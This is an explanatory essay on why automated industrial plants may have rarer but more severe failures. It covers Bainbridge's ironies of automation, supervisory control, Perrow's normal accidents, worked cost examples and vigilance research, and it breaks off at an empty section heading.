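# Why automated plants can fail more severely than manual ones: operators, supervision and the cost of failure

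## What operators do in an automated plant

In chemical works, power stations and factories, machines and computers keep temperatures, pressures, flows and levels at their targets, mostly without anyone touching a control. Operators choose the targets, watch the equipment and step in when something goes wrong. Since the early 1980s, psychologists and engineers have debated whether this automation makes failures rarer but the remaining ones worse, because the operators who must deal with them are out of practice and have lost track of what the plant is doing.

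A water tank shows what automation changes. Water runs out of the bottom at a rate that varies through the day, and an operator (the person who runs or supervises a plant or machine) keeps the level steady by hand. Every few minutes, the operator reads a gauge, compares the reading with the desired level, judges how far to open the supply valve, and turns it.

A control loop does the same job with three pieces of equipment. A sensor measures the level and sends a signal to a controller, which compares it with a target, called the setpoint, and computes how far the valve should open. An actuator, such as an electric motor, then moves the valve. The new level goes back to the controller as the next measurement, which engineers call feedback. *Process Controls*, a US Department of Energy training handbook for nuclear facilities, uses the tank as an example and calls the steps measurement, comparison,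 computation and correction. As long as the process stays within its normal range, the operator only has to choose the setpoint.

Two further devices are for times when the control loop fails to hold the level. An alarm turns on a light or sound when the level passes a limit, and somebody has to respond. A safety trip acts by itself. On a tank, it stops the pump and closes the inlet valve when the level passes a limit, whatever the control loop is doing. Engineers keep the trip separate from the loop because one faulty sensor could otherwise make both fail. If the level sensor sticks at 60 per cent while the tank goes on filling, the controller will hold the valve open, and an alarm or trip that shares the sensor will stay off. The trade journal Hydrocarbon Processing explains that the high-level alarm on a fuel tank needs its own sensor, separate from the ordinary gauge, for the same reason.

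The operator still has to watch the tank, adjust the setpoint when production changes, diagnose the trouble when the level strays, take manual control of the valve if the loop is at fault, and shut everything down if that fails. Most of these tasks come up rarely, but the operator must be able to do them. The Department of Energy holds that automatic control does not relieve operators of responsibility, and that they must be able to run the process by hand if the control system fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why this may be hard.

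A list of a plant's equipment may not show how much the plant depends on its people. *People Are a Critical Part of Safe Operations*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes a plant that had never overfilled its solvent tanks, even though it turned out to need new level devices at the proper height. One employee had prevented overfilling by watching the levels and ordering only enough solvent to fill a tank to 85 per cent, a rule nobody had written down. AIChE concludes that plants need their people but should not depend on them in this way, because a well-designed automatic shutoff is more reliable than a person closing valves when an alarm sounds.

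### Supervising many loops at once

Few operators look after only one tank, and a control room may serve hundreds of loops. Researchers call this work supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and watches while automation does the controlling. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a report of a US National Research Council workshop, traces the term to the similarity with managing people. A manager gives general directions, and staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary.

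They describe the work as a cycle of planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. On a site with twenty tanks, the operator plans which ones to fill tonight, enters the setpoints, watches the levels and makes small corrections, takes over a faulty valve, and remembers that the valve on tank four sticks in cold weather. Monitoring and small corrections repeat at short intervals, while what the operator has learned may not affect a plan for weeks. In *Automation*, Sheridan later listed diagnosis as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. That seems right, since an operator can intervene quickly and skilfully on a mistaken diagnosis.

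How work is divided between operators and machines also depends on how serious the event is. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy described, emergency cooling and similar safeguards started automatically in extreme conditions, and the operators took the follow-up actions. The operators handled less threatening faults entirely themselves.

Having one person supervise many loops saves a great deal of labour, but Sheridan and Hennessy write that the supervisor cannot be aware of everything happening in the system at once. Designers may extend this arrangement further. Nuclear Engineering International has reported on plans to run several small reactors from a single control room, possibly with a single operator.

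A supervisor needs situation awareness, which means knowing the current state of the plant, what it means and what will happen next. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* credits the formal definition to a 1995 paper by Mica Endsley, a researcher in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment). In the water tank example, suppose the level reads 70 per cent, exactly on target, and the supply valve is 80 per cent open. An operator who has seen both readings knows the current state. One who remembers that the valve is normally 40 per cent open understands that water is leaving somewhere it shouldn't. One who also sees that the valve is still opening can predict that it will reach its limit within the hour and that the level will then start to fall. An operator who only glanced at the level would miss the problem, which somebody turning the valve by hand would have noticed from the extra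 turns. Researchers describe operators as out of the loop when they have not been controlling the process and so lack a current picture of it.

### Stages and degrees of automation

So far automation has meant a loop that does everything for one quantity. Much of the equipment in a control room does less than that. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave the field its usual scheme, which divides a task into four stages and allows for more or less automation at each. On a tank site the stages might look like this:

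| Stage | A little automation | A lot of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The screen shows whichever readings the operator selects | Software filters the readings and puts the abnormal ones first |
| Analysing it | The screen plots each level over time | Software combines level and valve readings and reports a probable leak |
| Choosing an action | Software lists several possible responses | Software selects one response and the operator can only veto it |
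| Carrying it out | A motor moves one valve when the operator presses a button | The system runs the whole sequence that isolates the tank |

Researchers use the scheme to rank systems by their degree of automation, meaning how much of the task the machine does. A system has a higher degree if it does more within a stage or continues into a later one. Leak-detection software that also closes the valves is more automated than the same software without that function. This gives only a ranking, and some pairs of systems can't be ranked against each other. For example, software that diagnoses leaks very well but leaves the response to the operator is neither more nor less automated than a motorised valve sequence with no diagnosis. The ranking matters because of the lumberjack effect, the claim that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation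 fails.

### How often, and how bad

Any comparison of manual and automated plants must consider both the frequency of failures and their severity, which is the loss a failure causes. The expected loss per year is the frequency multiplied by the severity.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a hand-operated tank overflows once every two years and loses one cubic metre each time, an average of half a cubic metre a year. With a control loop, it overflows once every fifty years but loses twenty cubic metres, perhaps because nobody is nearby. The expected loss falls to 0.4 cubic metres a year, even though each overflow is twenty times worse. Because overflows are twenty-five times rarer, automation reduces the expected loss as long as each one is less than twenty-five times worse. A plant whose failures become rarer but worse can therefore be either safer or more dangerous overall.

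Safety equipment can change how often an accident happens without changing how much damage it does, or the reverse. Engineers grade safety trips by safety integrity level (SIL), a band for the probability that the trip will fail when the plant needs it. BOC's *Process safety SIL based systems* reproduces a table from the international standard in which a SIL 2 trip fails between once in 100 and once in 1,000 demands. If the water in a tank reaches the trip point once in ten years, a tank with such a trip should overflow once in 1,000 to 10,000 years. This calculation only works if the trip fails independently of whatever raised the water level, which is another reason to use separate sensors. The trip does not limit how far the water spreads if the tank does overflow, but a wall around the tank would.

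Automation can raise the average severity of failures just by preventing minor ones, even if operators remain skilled and attentive. Suppose that over a century a manual plant has 99 small spills, each costing one unit, and one large spill costing 100. The average cost per spill is about two. If automation prevents 90 of the small spills and does nothing about the large one, the average rises to nearly eleven, although no spill has become worse and the total cost has fallen from 199 to 109.

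"More severe" also has several meanings, which has caused a good deal of misunderstanding. It can mean more damage per failure, measured in injuries, money or litres of spilled product. It can mean that the operator performs worse at takeover, the return to manual control after automation fails or hands back the task. The operator may be slower to notice and diagnose the problem, and less skilled at operating the valve. It can also mean that more of the plant goes wrong at once. If twenty tanks share one controller and it stops, all twenty are affected, whereas a person who opens one valve too far affects one tank.

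Poor operator performance, widespread failure and costly damage often occur together, but not always. An operator who takes six minutes to respond instead of two has performed worse, but the delay causes no damage if a trip has already stopped the pump. A dead controller may bring twenty tanks to a safe halt, a very broad failure that costs little. Evidence of one kind of severity is therefore at best indirect evidence of another, and most of the experimental evidence concerns operator performance.

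### Failures of the automation and failures of the plant

The plant can fail while the control loop works perfectly, as when a pipe under the tank cracks, and the automation can fail while the pipes and tank are sound, as when the level sensor sticks. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a component that breaks from a design that follows its rules in a situation its designers did not foresee. Here, an automation failure is any case in which the automation stops, acts wrongly, or meets conditions outside its design. This includes a controller that overfills a tank because of a false reading, even though its software has no bug.

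Theory predicts different effects of automation depending on whether the plant or the automation fails. When the plant fails and the automation works, more automation should help, since the software can find the leak and close the valves. When the automation itself fails, the operator has to work without that help, possibly after months of depending on it. The lumberjack effect is a claim about the second situation only.

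Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested that claim with professional operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator. The operators used a computerised procedure system at several degrees of automation, and the failure was a valve that did not close. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is degree of automation), objected that the valve belonged to the plant's pressure relief system and that the procedure system itself had not failed. They argued that a proper test would have required the procedure system to stop working or recommend a wrong step.

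This is a fair point about their own hypothesis. But the valve also stopped the procedure system from going on to its next step, so plant and automation were less clearly separated in the simulator than on paper. Valves are hard to classify in general, because the same valve can be part of the pipework and the last link in a control loop. An operator who sees a level rising has to lower it first and can work out afterwards whether the plant or the automation was at fault. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, have since argued that narrow and broad definitions can each limit what a model of human performance can explain. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, would go broader still and place each failure within the whole system of people and machines around it. A researcher who counts only dead or faulty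 software will find few automation failures in the accident record, while one who counts every mishap in an automated plant will classify nearly all of them as automation failures.

### What researchers can measure

In 1984, Sheridan and Hennessy identified the basic difficulty in studying operators. Researchers can observe real work in a plant, but they can't make the plant fail on purpose. They can produce failures on demand in a large simulator, but it is expensive and participants need long training. A small laboratory task is cheap and tightly controlled, but it may leave out whatever matters most in a plant. Many laboratory participants have also never worked in a control room. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran three large experiments on how to use novices in control-room research, then a fourth with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator to check the findings.

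Depending on the study, experiments in simulators and laboratories may measure how well people carry out routine tasks, how heavy they find the workload, how much they know about the state of the plant, or how quickly and accurately they take over when the automation fails. They do not measure damage, because simulated failures cause none. Studies of skill retention measure only how quickly people lose an ability they have stopped using, not how much of it they would need in an emergency.

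Evidence about damage has to come from accidents. Investigators can reconstruct a single event almost minute by minute, including what the operators saw and when, but they study only the cases that went badly. An operator who notices a stuck valve and closes it by hand seldom prompts an inquiry. Injury and accident statistics cover many plants and can, in principle, show both frequency and severity, but only if someone recorded how automated each plant was, and that information is often missing. Trials of remedies such as simulator practice or better alarms give indirect evidence about causes. If restoring practice improves how well operators take over from the automation, lost practice was probably part of the problem.

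## The argument that automation makes failures rarer but worse

The argument has two parts, one about operators and one about plants. Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London, set out the first in a five-page paper. She argued that automation still requires operators to take over but removes the practice and knowledge they need to do so. Engineers and sociologists have since added most of the second part, which explains why a badly handled failure might also be expensive.

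### What automation does to operators

Designers automate a process because machines control it better than people do, and a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. Bainbridge pointed out that this leaves operators with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. On a tank site, control loops handle the ordinary filling and emptying. The operators keep the jobs that nobody could write rules for, such as deciding which of two disagreeing gauges to believe, or restarting the site after a power cut with half the valves in the wrong position. Their work therefore gets harder on average as soon as the automation starts, even before they lose any skills.

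Operators begin to lose practice once a plant is automated. Bainbridge cited studies in which process operators moved a quantity from one steady value to another. Experienced operators made few adjustments, and the quantity moved smoothly to its new value. With inexperienced operators, it swung above and below the target. An operator who fills tanks by hand every day knows how far to open the valve, and closes it a little early because the gauge lags behind the water. After two years without doing this, the operator waits for the gauge, closes the valve too late, drains off too much and has to start again.

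The swinging level also makes diagnosis harder, because the operator can't easily tell whether it comes from a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction. The plant probably does have a fault, since the operator had to take over. Bainbridge concluded that an operator taking over needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but one who is out of practice is less skilled, and busier because of the extra corrections.

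Diagnosis depends on knowing how the plant behaves, and that knowledge fades too when operators rarely use it. Bainbridge compared it to a school subject that you passed an exam in and have not thought about since. She also held that people acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, and that they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. If so, an operator who has always worked with automation may never have acquired it.

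In 1983, former manual operators were supervising the automated plants, and Bainbridge reported concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. An operator who was 25 that year is 68 now, so nearly everyone who learned by hand in those plants has retired. If the concern was justified, the plants' early record depended partly on experience that automation had not produced and could not replace. Later studies have measured how fast such skills fade.

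An operator also needs a current picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Bainbridge wrote that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They were forming conclusions more than collecting readings, for example that tank four was filling slowly and would need the second pump by nine o'clock. An operator who has only been watching the automation has few such conclusions. If a failure needs a response within two minutes, that operator has to act on whatever the screen shows then.

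Watching closely would keep an operator's picture of the plant up to date, but Bainbridge thought nobody could do it for long. Citing Norman Mackworth's 1950 work on vigilance, she claimed that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Laboratory experiments have since tested this with automation. Plants therefore have to rely on alarms, but alarms can fail too, and an operator who has seen them work for years is unlikely to check them. She added that making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

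Manual operators miss things too. Bainbridge acknowledged that they notice odd behaviour in the quantities they are controlling but may be just as poor as operators of automated plants at noticing changes elsewhere. No manual crew in a plant with hundreds of control loops ever had the whole picture either, so the fair comparison is between manual and supervisory crews who each see only part of the plant.

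Computers that make complicated decisions are also hard to supervise. Suppose a computer sets the flows for twenty tanks, taking account of electricity prices, orders and temperatures, because it does this better than any operator could. The operator has to check that it is working properly but can't redo the calculation in time. An operator who disagrees with the result has no good reason to think the computer is the one that is wrong. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, which seems too strong in general, because an operator who could never have produced the schedule can still see that it will overfill tank nine. Bainbridge herself accepted that operators could judge whether a decision was acceptable, so the difficulty is greatest with errors that look reasonable.

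She was also concerned about how the job affects operators. Monitoring is boring but carries a lot of responsibility, and it gives operators no chance to acquire the skills they need to meet that responsibility. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

In her view, perhaps the final irony was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the most spending on operator training. Operators get weekly practice at taking over if a plant's automation fails every week, but almost none if it fails once in ten years. This lack of practice helps to make each takeover go badly, so more reliable automation alone can't solve the problem.

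Bainbridge did not prove much of this argument. Her short paper supported its steps with a handful of studies, several of them from aviation, and with her knowledge of particular plants. Some of the steps could be true even if others are false. For instance, operators might lose their control skills while alarms fully make up for their lapses in attention. All the steps concern how well operators perform, and whether poor performance leads to a large loss depends on the plant.

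### What automation does to the plant

A control loop counteracts anything that moves a quantity off its target, including faults. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, give the example of a reactor with fouling, a build-up of deposits that makes cooling less effective. The controller keeps the temperature on target by opening the cooling valve further, until the valve is fully open. After that, cooling alone can't hold the temperature, and somebody has to reduce the flow into the reactor.

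As with the leaking tank, an operator turning the valve by hand would have noticed. The operator of the automated reactor sees a normal temperature for weeks or months, then has to take over a reactor that is heating up with no cooling in reserve. Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way until the trend is beyond control.

Sometimes the control loop compensates for a fault, which may then stay hidden indefinitely. Researchers often compare fault-detection methods on a simulated chemical plant called the Tennessee Eastman process, and one of its standard faults is a sudden rise in the temperature of the cooling water. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) shows that after about ten hours, all 41 measurements are back at their earlier values, and only the flow of cooling water, which the control system has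 increased, is still abnormal. Anyone looking only at the measurements would conclude that the disturbance had passed. The disturbance has done no harm, but the plant now has less spare cooling.

In both examples, the position of the valve or the flow of cooling water shows evidence of the fault, so how well a loop hides it depends largely on what the control room displays. Bainbridge recommended that the automation monitor for unusual movements, and that automatic systems "fail obviously" instead of deteriorating gradually. An alarm on the valve position would reveal the fault in the reactor, but would give the operators one more alarm to deal with.

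*Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017), a former US accident investigator's review of Bainbridge's influence, describes an example from aviation. A Boeing 747 lost power in one of its four engines, and the autopilot steered against the uneven thrust more and more strongly until it reached its limit and disengaged. The aircraft went into a steep dive, and the pilots recovered only just in time.

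Automation can also spread a fault. In August 2018, staff at the chipmaker TSMC made an ordinary mistake while installing software on a new machine, and when they connected the machine to the company's network, a virus spread from it. Without the network, the mistake would have affected one machine. *TSMC Details Impact of Computer Virus Incident* (TSMC, 2018) estimated the cost at about 3 per cent of the quarter's revenue, and TSMC's annual report later put the loss at US$85 million. The company expected to recover the delayed shipments in the following quarter, so the failure was broad but fairly short.

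In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several devices at once. This matters most for safety equipment, which often relies on duplicate devices. Suppose that two level sensors each fail on one demand in 100. If they fail independently, both will fail together once in 10,000 demands. If one in ten of each sensor's failures comes from something that affects both, such as a blockage in a pipe they share, they will fail together about once in 1,000. Adding the second sensor then reduces failures about tenfold, instead of the hundredfold expected if they failed independently.

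More analysis of this has been published for aviation than for industry. *Risks Out-of-Control* (Woods, 2025) summarises a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, which found that hidden connections between automated systems could make backup equipment behave like a single point of failure. One automated system could also obscure another's misbehaviour, or compensate for it until the aircraft was in an unusual state, harder to recover from. The researchers chose cases in which something had gone wrong, so their work shows how such failures unfold but not how common they are.

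Even a failure that is neither hidden nor widespread can become serious if nobody has time to deal with it. The sociologist Charles Perrow called systems with little slack tightly coupled. In such a plant, according to *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, delays are impossible, the steps must follow a fixed order, and there is little to spare in supplies, equipment or staff. Suppose one unit feeds another through a tank that holds four hours' supply. If the first unit stops, the operators have four hours to find out why before the second runs dry. If the owners replace the tank with a cheaper one that holds twenty minutes' supply, the operators may have to act before they have built up a picture of what is happening, which Bainbridge says takes fifteen to thirty minutes.

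Having fewer operators can also make a failure worse. If the controller shared by twenty tanks fails, five operators each have four valves to work by hand, but if automation has allowed the owners to keep only one operator, that person has all twenty.

Perrow's theory, which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, adds a second property, interactive complexity. In a complex plant, small failures can combine in ways that neither designers nor operators foresaw. For example, if a chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, trouble in one can appear in the other. Perrow argued that plants that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually, though rarely, have accidents that nobody could have prevented. They also need two incompatible kinds of management, because fast processes require quick decisions from the centre, while only the operators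 close to the equipment may be able to understand an unexpected combination of failures.

Automation is not the cause of tight coupling. Owners choose small stocks and lean crews because they are cheaper, though good automatic control makes them easier to manage. Perrow classed nuclear and chemical plants as complex and tightly coupled, but most manufacturing as loosely coupled, with simple interactions. When a machine in a furniture factory stops, unfinished chairs usually pile up. The argument that automation makes failures worse should therefore be much stronger for a refinery than for a typical factory.

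The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods call automation "wrong, strong and silent" when it acts with great power on a mistaken picture of the situation and gives little indication of what it is doing. They build on the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, whose actions would be right if the world matched their model of it. The water tank with the stuck level sensor is a simple example. The controller reopens the valve whenever the operator closes it, because filling the tank would be correct if the reading were true, and the screen shows a steady level and no alarm. A smaller valve would have given the operator more time, and a second gauge on the screen would have given some warning.

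The best-known example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software acting on readings from a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had not told pilots about the software before the first crash.

### A worked example

Even if all of this is right, automation may still reduce the total loss. In an invented example, operators in a manual plant have to deal with 20 disturbances a year. After automation, they have to take over only once in ten years, but they are much more likely to fail when they do, and each failure costs ten times as much.

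| | Manual plant | Automated plant |
|---|---|---|
| Times a year that operators must act | 20 | 0.1 |
| Share of those on which they fail | 2% | 30% |
| Failures a year | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Cost of each failure | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected loss a year | $20,000 | $15,000 |

When they have to act, the automated plant's operators are fifteen times as likely to fail as the manual plant's, and each failure costs ten times as much. Together these would raise the expected loss 150-fold, but the automated plant's operators have to act 200 times less often, so the expected loss falls by a quarter. It would stay below the manual plant's $20,000 a year unless the operators failed on at least 40 per cent of takeovers.

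If operators still fail on 30 per cent of takeovers, automation loses its advantage when it hands back control once every seven and a half years instead of once every ten. No single plant could measure these rates from its own record, since observing ten takeovers would take a century. The owners would have to rely on simulators or on records pooled from many similar plants.

The two plants also lose money in different patterns, which averages don't show. Over thirty years, the manual plant can expect about twelve failures costing $600,000 in all. If failures in the automated plant happen independently and at random, it has about a 41 per cent chance of no failures in that time and about a 23 per cent chance of two or more, which would cost at least $1 million. An owner who could not survive a bad decade might reasonably prefer the manual plant despite its higher average loss.

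Part of the rise from 2 to 30 per cent occurs because the automation has dealt with the easy disturbances, and the ones that remain would be hard for anyone. Suppose that a crew in full practice would fail on 15 per cent of them. Restoring the operators' skills would then halve the expected loss, saving $7,500 a year. More practice would not reduce the rest, so the owners would have to make takeovers rarer or easier, or make failures cheaper.

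### Where the argument is weaker

The simplest way to make failures cheaper is to stop the plant. Bainbridge wrote that where shutdown is simple and costs little, the straightforward solution is to shut down automatically. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) estimates the cost of such stops in a simulated chemical plant with eight control loops, 22 alarms and eleven independent safety functions. The simulation ran twenty scenarios, each with one or more faults. When nobody intervened, eighteen of the twenty ended in a plant stop. The total loss, at the paper's assumed prices, was $399,000, or roughly $22,000 a stop.

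Doing nothing is about the worst an operator can do in a takeover without making matters worse, yet in that plant it led to a limited loss of production. Suppose the operators in the worked example failed at every takeover. If each failure ended in a stop costing $22,000, except for one in 100 where the trip also failed and the full $500,000 was lost, the expected loss would be about $2,700 a year. Failures would then be rarer than in the manual plant, and most would cost less.

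Some processes can't simply be stopped. An aircraft in flight has to keep flying until it can land, and a nuclear reactor needs cooling after shutdown because it goes on producing heat. Bainbridge's advice depended on the time available. If operators have several minutes, they can work out what is happening and shut the plant down themselves. If they have somewhat less, they can gain time with responses they have rehearsed on a realistic simulator. A failure that develops within seconds needs an automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the plant. Bainbridge also noted that a plant may have automatic shutdown but manual start-up. An automatic shutdown that saves operators from a difficult takeover may therefore give them another rarely practised task a few hours later.

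The argument can also make manual control look safer than it was. *Accidents, Normal* estimates that the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, and attributes both that disaster and the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl to large, avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers. Operators at Chernobyl had disabled some of the reactor's automatic protection. In Perrow's terms, neither disaster was a true system accident. System accidents are much rarer than accidents in which a single component fails and which better care would have prevented.

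Luck also strongly affects severity. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over twenty years that could have been as catastrophic but were not, because other conditions, such as an unfavorable wind or a large population nearby, were missing. The explosion that wrecked the Flixborough chemical works in England in 1974 happened on a Saturday, when few people were at work. Comparing the worst accidents at manual plants with the worst at automated ones would therefore reveal little about the effect of automation, even if there were enough accidents to compare.

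Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think that Perrow was right about complexity and tight coupling but too pessimistic about what engineers can do. They say he considered only one way of making a plant safer, adding backup equipment, which does add complexity. They cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium added as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also use a less hazardous material, remove connections between units, or fit interlocks that prevent a dangerous sequence of actions. These measures limit the damage however badly the operators perform, but they may make the plant less efficient. Dulac and colleagues accept that deciding how much risk to tolerate is partly a moral and political question.

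Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, disagreed that there is too much automation. Norman blamed an intermediate kind, which is capable enough to take control away from people but can't handle every abnormal situation, and which doesn't give the continual feedback that human colleagues give one another. He argued that designers should make it either simpler or more capable. Better feedback would help with hidden faults and silent controllers, since a system that reported how much heating or cooling it needed to hold a temperature would hide much less. It would help less with lost practice, because an operator can be well informed about a valve and still be out of practice at using it.

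Automation has become more capable, and some of the jobs designers once left to operators may no longer need a person. Vyas and Mercangöz also let software agents based on large language models diagnose the faults in their simulated plant and choose the responses. Plant stops fell from eighteen to between five and eight with three of the four models, when there was some form of check on the proposed actions.

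The checks are relevant to what Bainbridge called the impossible task. For the fourth model, a small one, fixed rules about which actions were permissible reduced the stops from 13 to 7, while using a language model as the judge increased them to 15. This result comes from one small model in one simulated plant, but it suggests that a computer's decision can be checked without repeating its reasoning. In four scenarios where the condenser lost its cooling, none of the single actions that the researchers tested worked. If such agents come into use, operators will take over even less often, and when they do, it will be in the cases the software could not handle.

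Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, make the more basic criticism that the field has treated people as unreliable components since its early years, when the psychologist Paul Fitts compared the fallibility of humans and machines. On this view, variation in how people work is a defect to be fixed with training, procedures, better design and automation. Hollnagel and Dekker consider variation indispensable because no designer can foresee the conditions in which people will use a system, and it mostly works because people adapt. In one study they cite, anaesthetists and technicians had to devise an elaborate way of setting up new monitoring equipment before each operation so that they could follow rapid changes in a patient's blood pressure.

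On this view, the worked example leaves out part of what operators contribute. It counts the 2 per cent of disturbances on which the manual operators fail, but not any trouble they prevent before anyone records a disturbance. Without that prevention, an automated plant might have more disturbances. Hollnagel and Dekker also criticise the assumption that a machine can take over one part of a job and leave the rest unchanged, an issue they think Bainbridge did not address explicitly.

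Hollnagel and Dekker's paper is a short essay with no measurements, and its examples come mainly from aviation and medicine. It is a stronger criticism of the usual remedies than of Bainbridge, who had already written that more advanced control systems may make the operator more crucial. She also thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Both papers give a reason to be wary of using stricter procedures to make up for lost skills. But adaptable people also make mistakes, and Hollnagel and Dekker themselves want to keep variation within acceptable limits, which leaves the practical question of where those limits lie.

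Strauch reviewed Bainbridge's ironies and found that most of them still held. Operators had to take over in very difficult circumstances, with skills they had not been using, and monitoring and alarms continued to cause problems. The review's one case from industry was an oil pipeline that ruptured in Michigan in 2010. Control-room staff misread the alarms for more than 17 hours. Bainbridge had warned that calling a supervisor may not help, because the supervisor is out of practice too, and in this case the supervisors made the same mistake as the operators.

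Strauch added some more recent ironies. Automation can conceal weak skills that an operator had all along, as with an airline captain who had failed flight examinations and relied on the autopilot for difficult landings. Designers add more functions than anyone can master in the training provided, so people can be fully qualified on a system they don't fully understand. Training costs money and brings in no revenue, so companies have little reason to provide more than regulators require. Strauch doubted that the ironies would ever go away. Nobody can guarantee that a system is free of flaws, so the public and regulators will keep demanding that people be ready to step in.

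Strauch reports in the same review that accidents in refineries, nuclear power stations and air transport had become less frequent, and credits this partly to more reliable equipment and better training. That supports the claim that failures have become rarer, but the review contains little evidence on whether they have become worse. Strauch argues that automation can turn a small error into a disaster, and cites two airliners, one in Nepal and one in Colombia, that flew into mountains while their crews were trying to sort out a navigation problem with the flight computer. Strauch thinks pilots of less automated aircraft would probably have noticed and corrected the original errors. That may well be true, but an investigation of those two crashes can't show how often pilots of older aircraft made similar errors and also flew into mountains.

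## Laboratory experiments on watching automation

Much of the argument about operators depends on whether people can keep a useful watch on a machine that nearly always works, and this is the easiest part to test in a laboratory. The research began with a problem in the Second World War. British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines, and although they were well trained and had every reason to try, they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to investigate.

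Mackworth's clock test simulated the radar operator's job. For two hours, participants watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and had to report the occasional jump of two steps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book, detection fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more gradually. Later experiments found the same pattern so often that psychologists named it the vigilance decrement. The fall is usually over within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

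Watchers miss signals from the start, and their detection rate declines until it levels off after roughly half an hour. Bainbridge made this decline sound steeper than it was by putting the limit of an effective watch at about half an hour. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review from Dalhousie University, reproduces results from three laboratories in which about 30 signals appeared each hour. Detection fell from about 85 per cent to near 75 in one laboratory, and from around 70 per cent to slightly above 50 in the other two.

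The decline is also fairly easy to interrupt. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, although urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second pause every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. A control room with telephones, colleagues and other jobs already has some of these interruptions.

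Having more to watch doesn't have a consistent effect on detection. One experimenter asked people to monitor three displays and found that detection began to fall with the first signals. Others used between six and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, but their participants missed many signals throughout. In a control room with hundreds of readings, that constant level of misses may matter more than a decline over time.

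### Looking for rare defects

Quality control in a factory is similar to Mackworth's task, because an inspector looks at one item after another and nearly all of them are good. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun ran a similar laboratory experiment. Every two seconds, participants saw a row of six discs, and they had to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger than the others. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2 to 36 per cent. When larger discs were rarer, participants detected a smaller proportion of them and raised fewer false alarms.

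Psychologists borrowed signal detection theory to analyse such results. It separates two reasons for missing a signal. The watcher may have become worse at telling signals from everything else, or may want stronger evidence before reporting one. Baddeley and Colquhoun's participants wanted stronger evidence as the session went on, especially when odd discs were rare, but they remained equally able to tell rows with an odd disc from rows without one. Mackworth's watchers may have missed more jumps partly because they were learning how seldom the pointer jumped. Researchers still disagree about this, and *The vigilance decrement* adds the possibility that people stop looking for a while, which would reduce both detections and false alarms.

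Suppose an inspector rates how bad each item looks, on a scale where good items average 0, defective ones average 2, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1, and rejects anything above a threshold. If a proportion *p* of items is defective, the threshold that gives the fewest mistakes is 1 + ½ ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which rises as defects become rarer.

| Items that are defective | Best threshold | Defects caught | Good items rejected |
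|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 1.29 | 76% | 10% |
| 2% | 2.95 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 4.45 | under 1% | almost none |

The inspector's eyesight is equally good in all three rows. At 2 per cent, catching one more defect means rejecting so many good items that the total number of mistakes goes up.

The last row roughly describes a person checking the output of a good automatic inspection system. If 2 per cent of items are defective and an AI camera system removes 95 per cent of those, about one in 1,000 of the items it passes is still defective. By this calculation, a person rechecking them and trying to make as few mistakes as possible would add almost nothing. Real inspectors won't follow the formula exactly, and they can look again at a doubtful item, so the table is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

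Managers can influence the threshold. If missing a defect costs 50 times as much as rejecting a good item, the best threshold when 2 per cent of items are defective drops to about 1. The inspector then catches 84 per cent of defects and rejects 16 per cent of good items. Training may help too, since people who first practise with frequent signals still do better when signals become rare. An inspector could train on batches with extra defects.

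### Watching while doing something else

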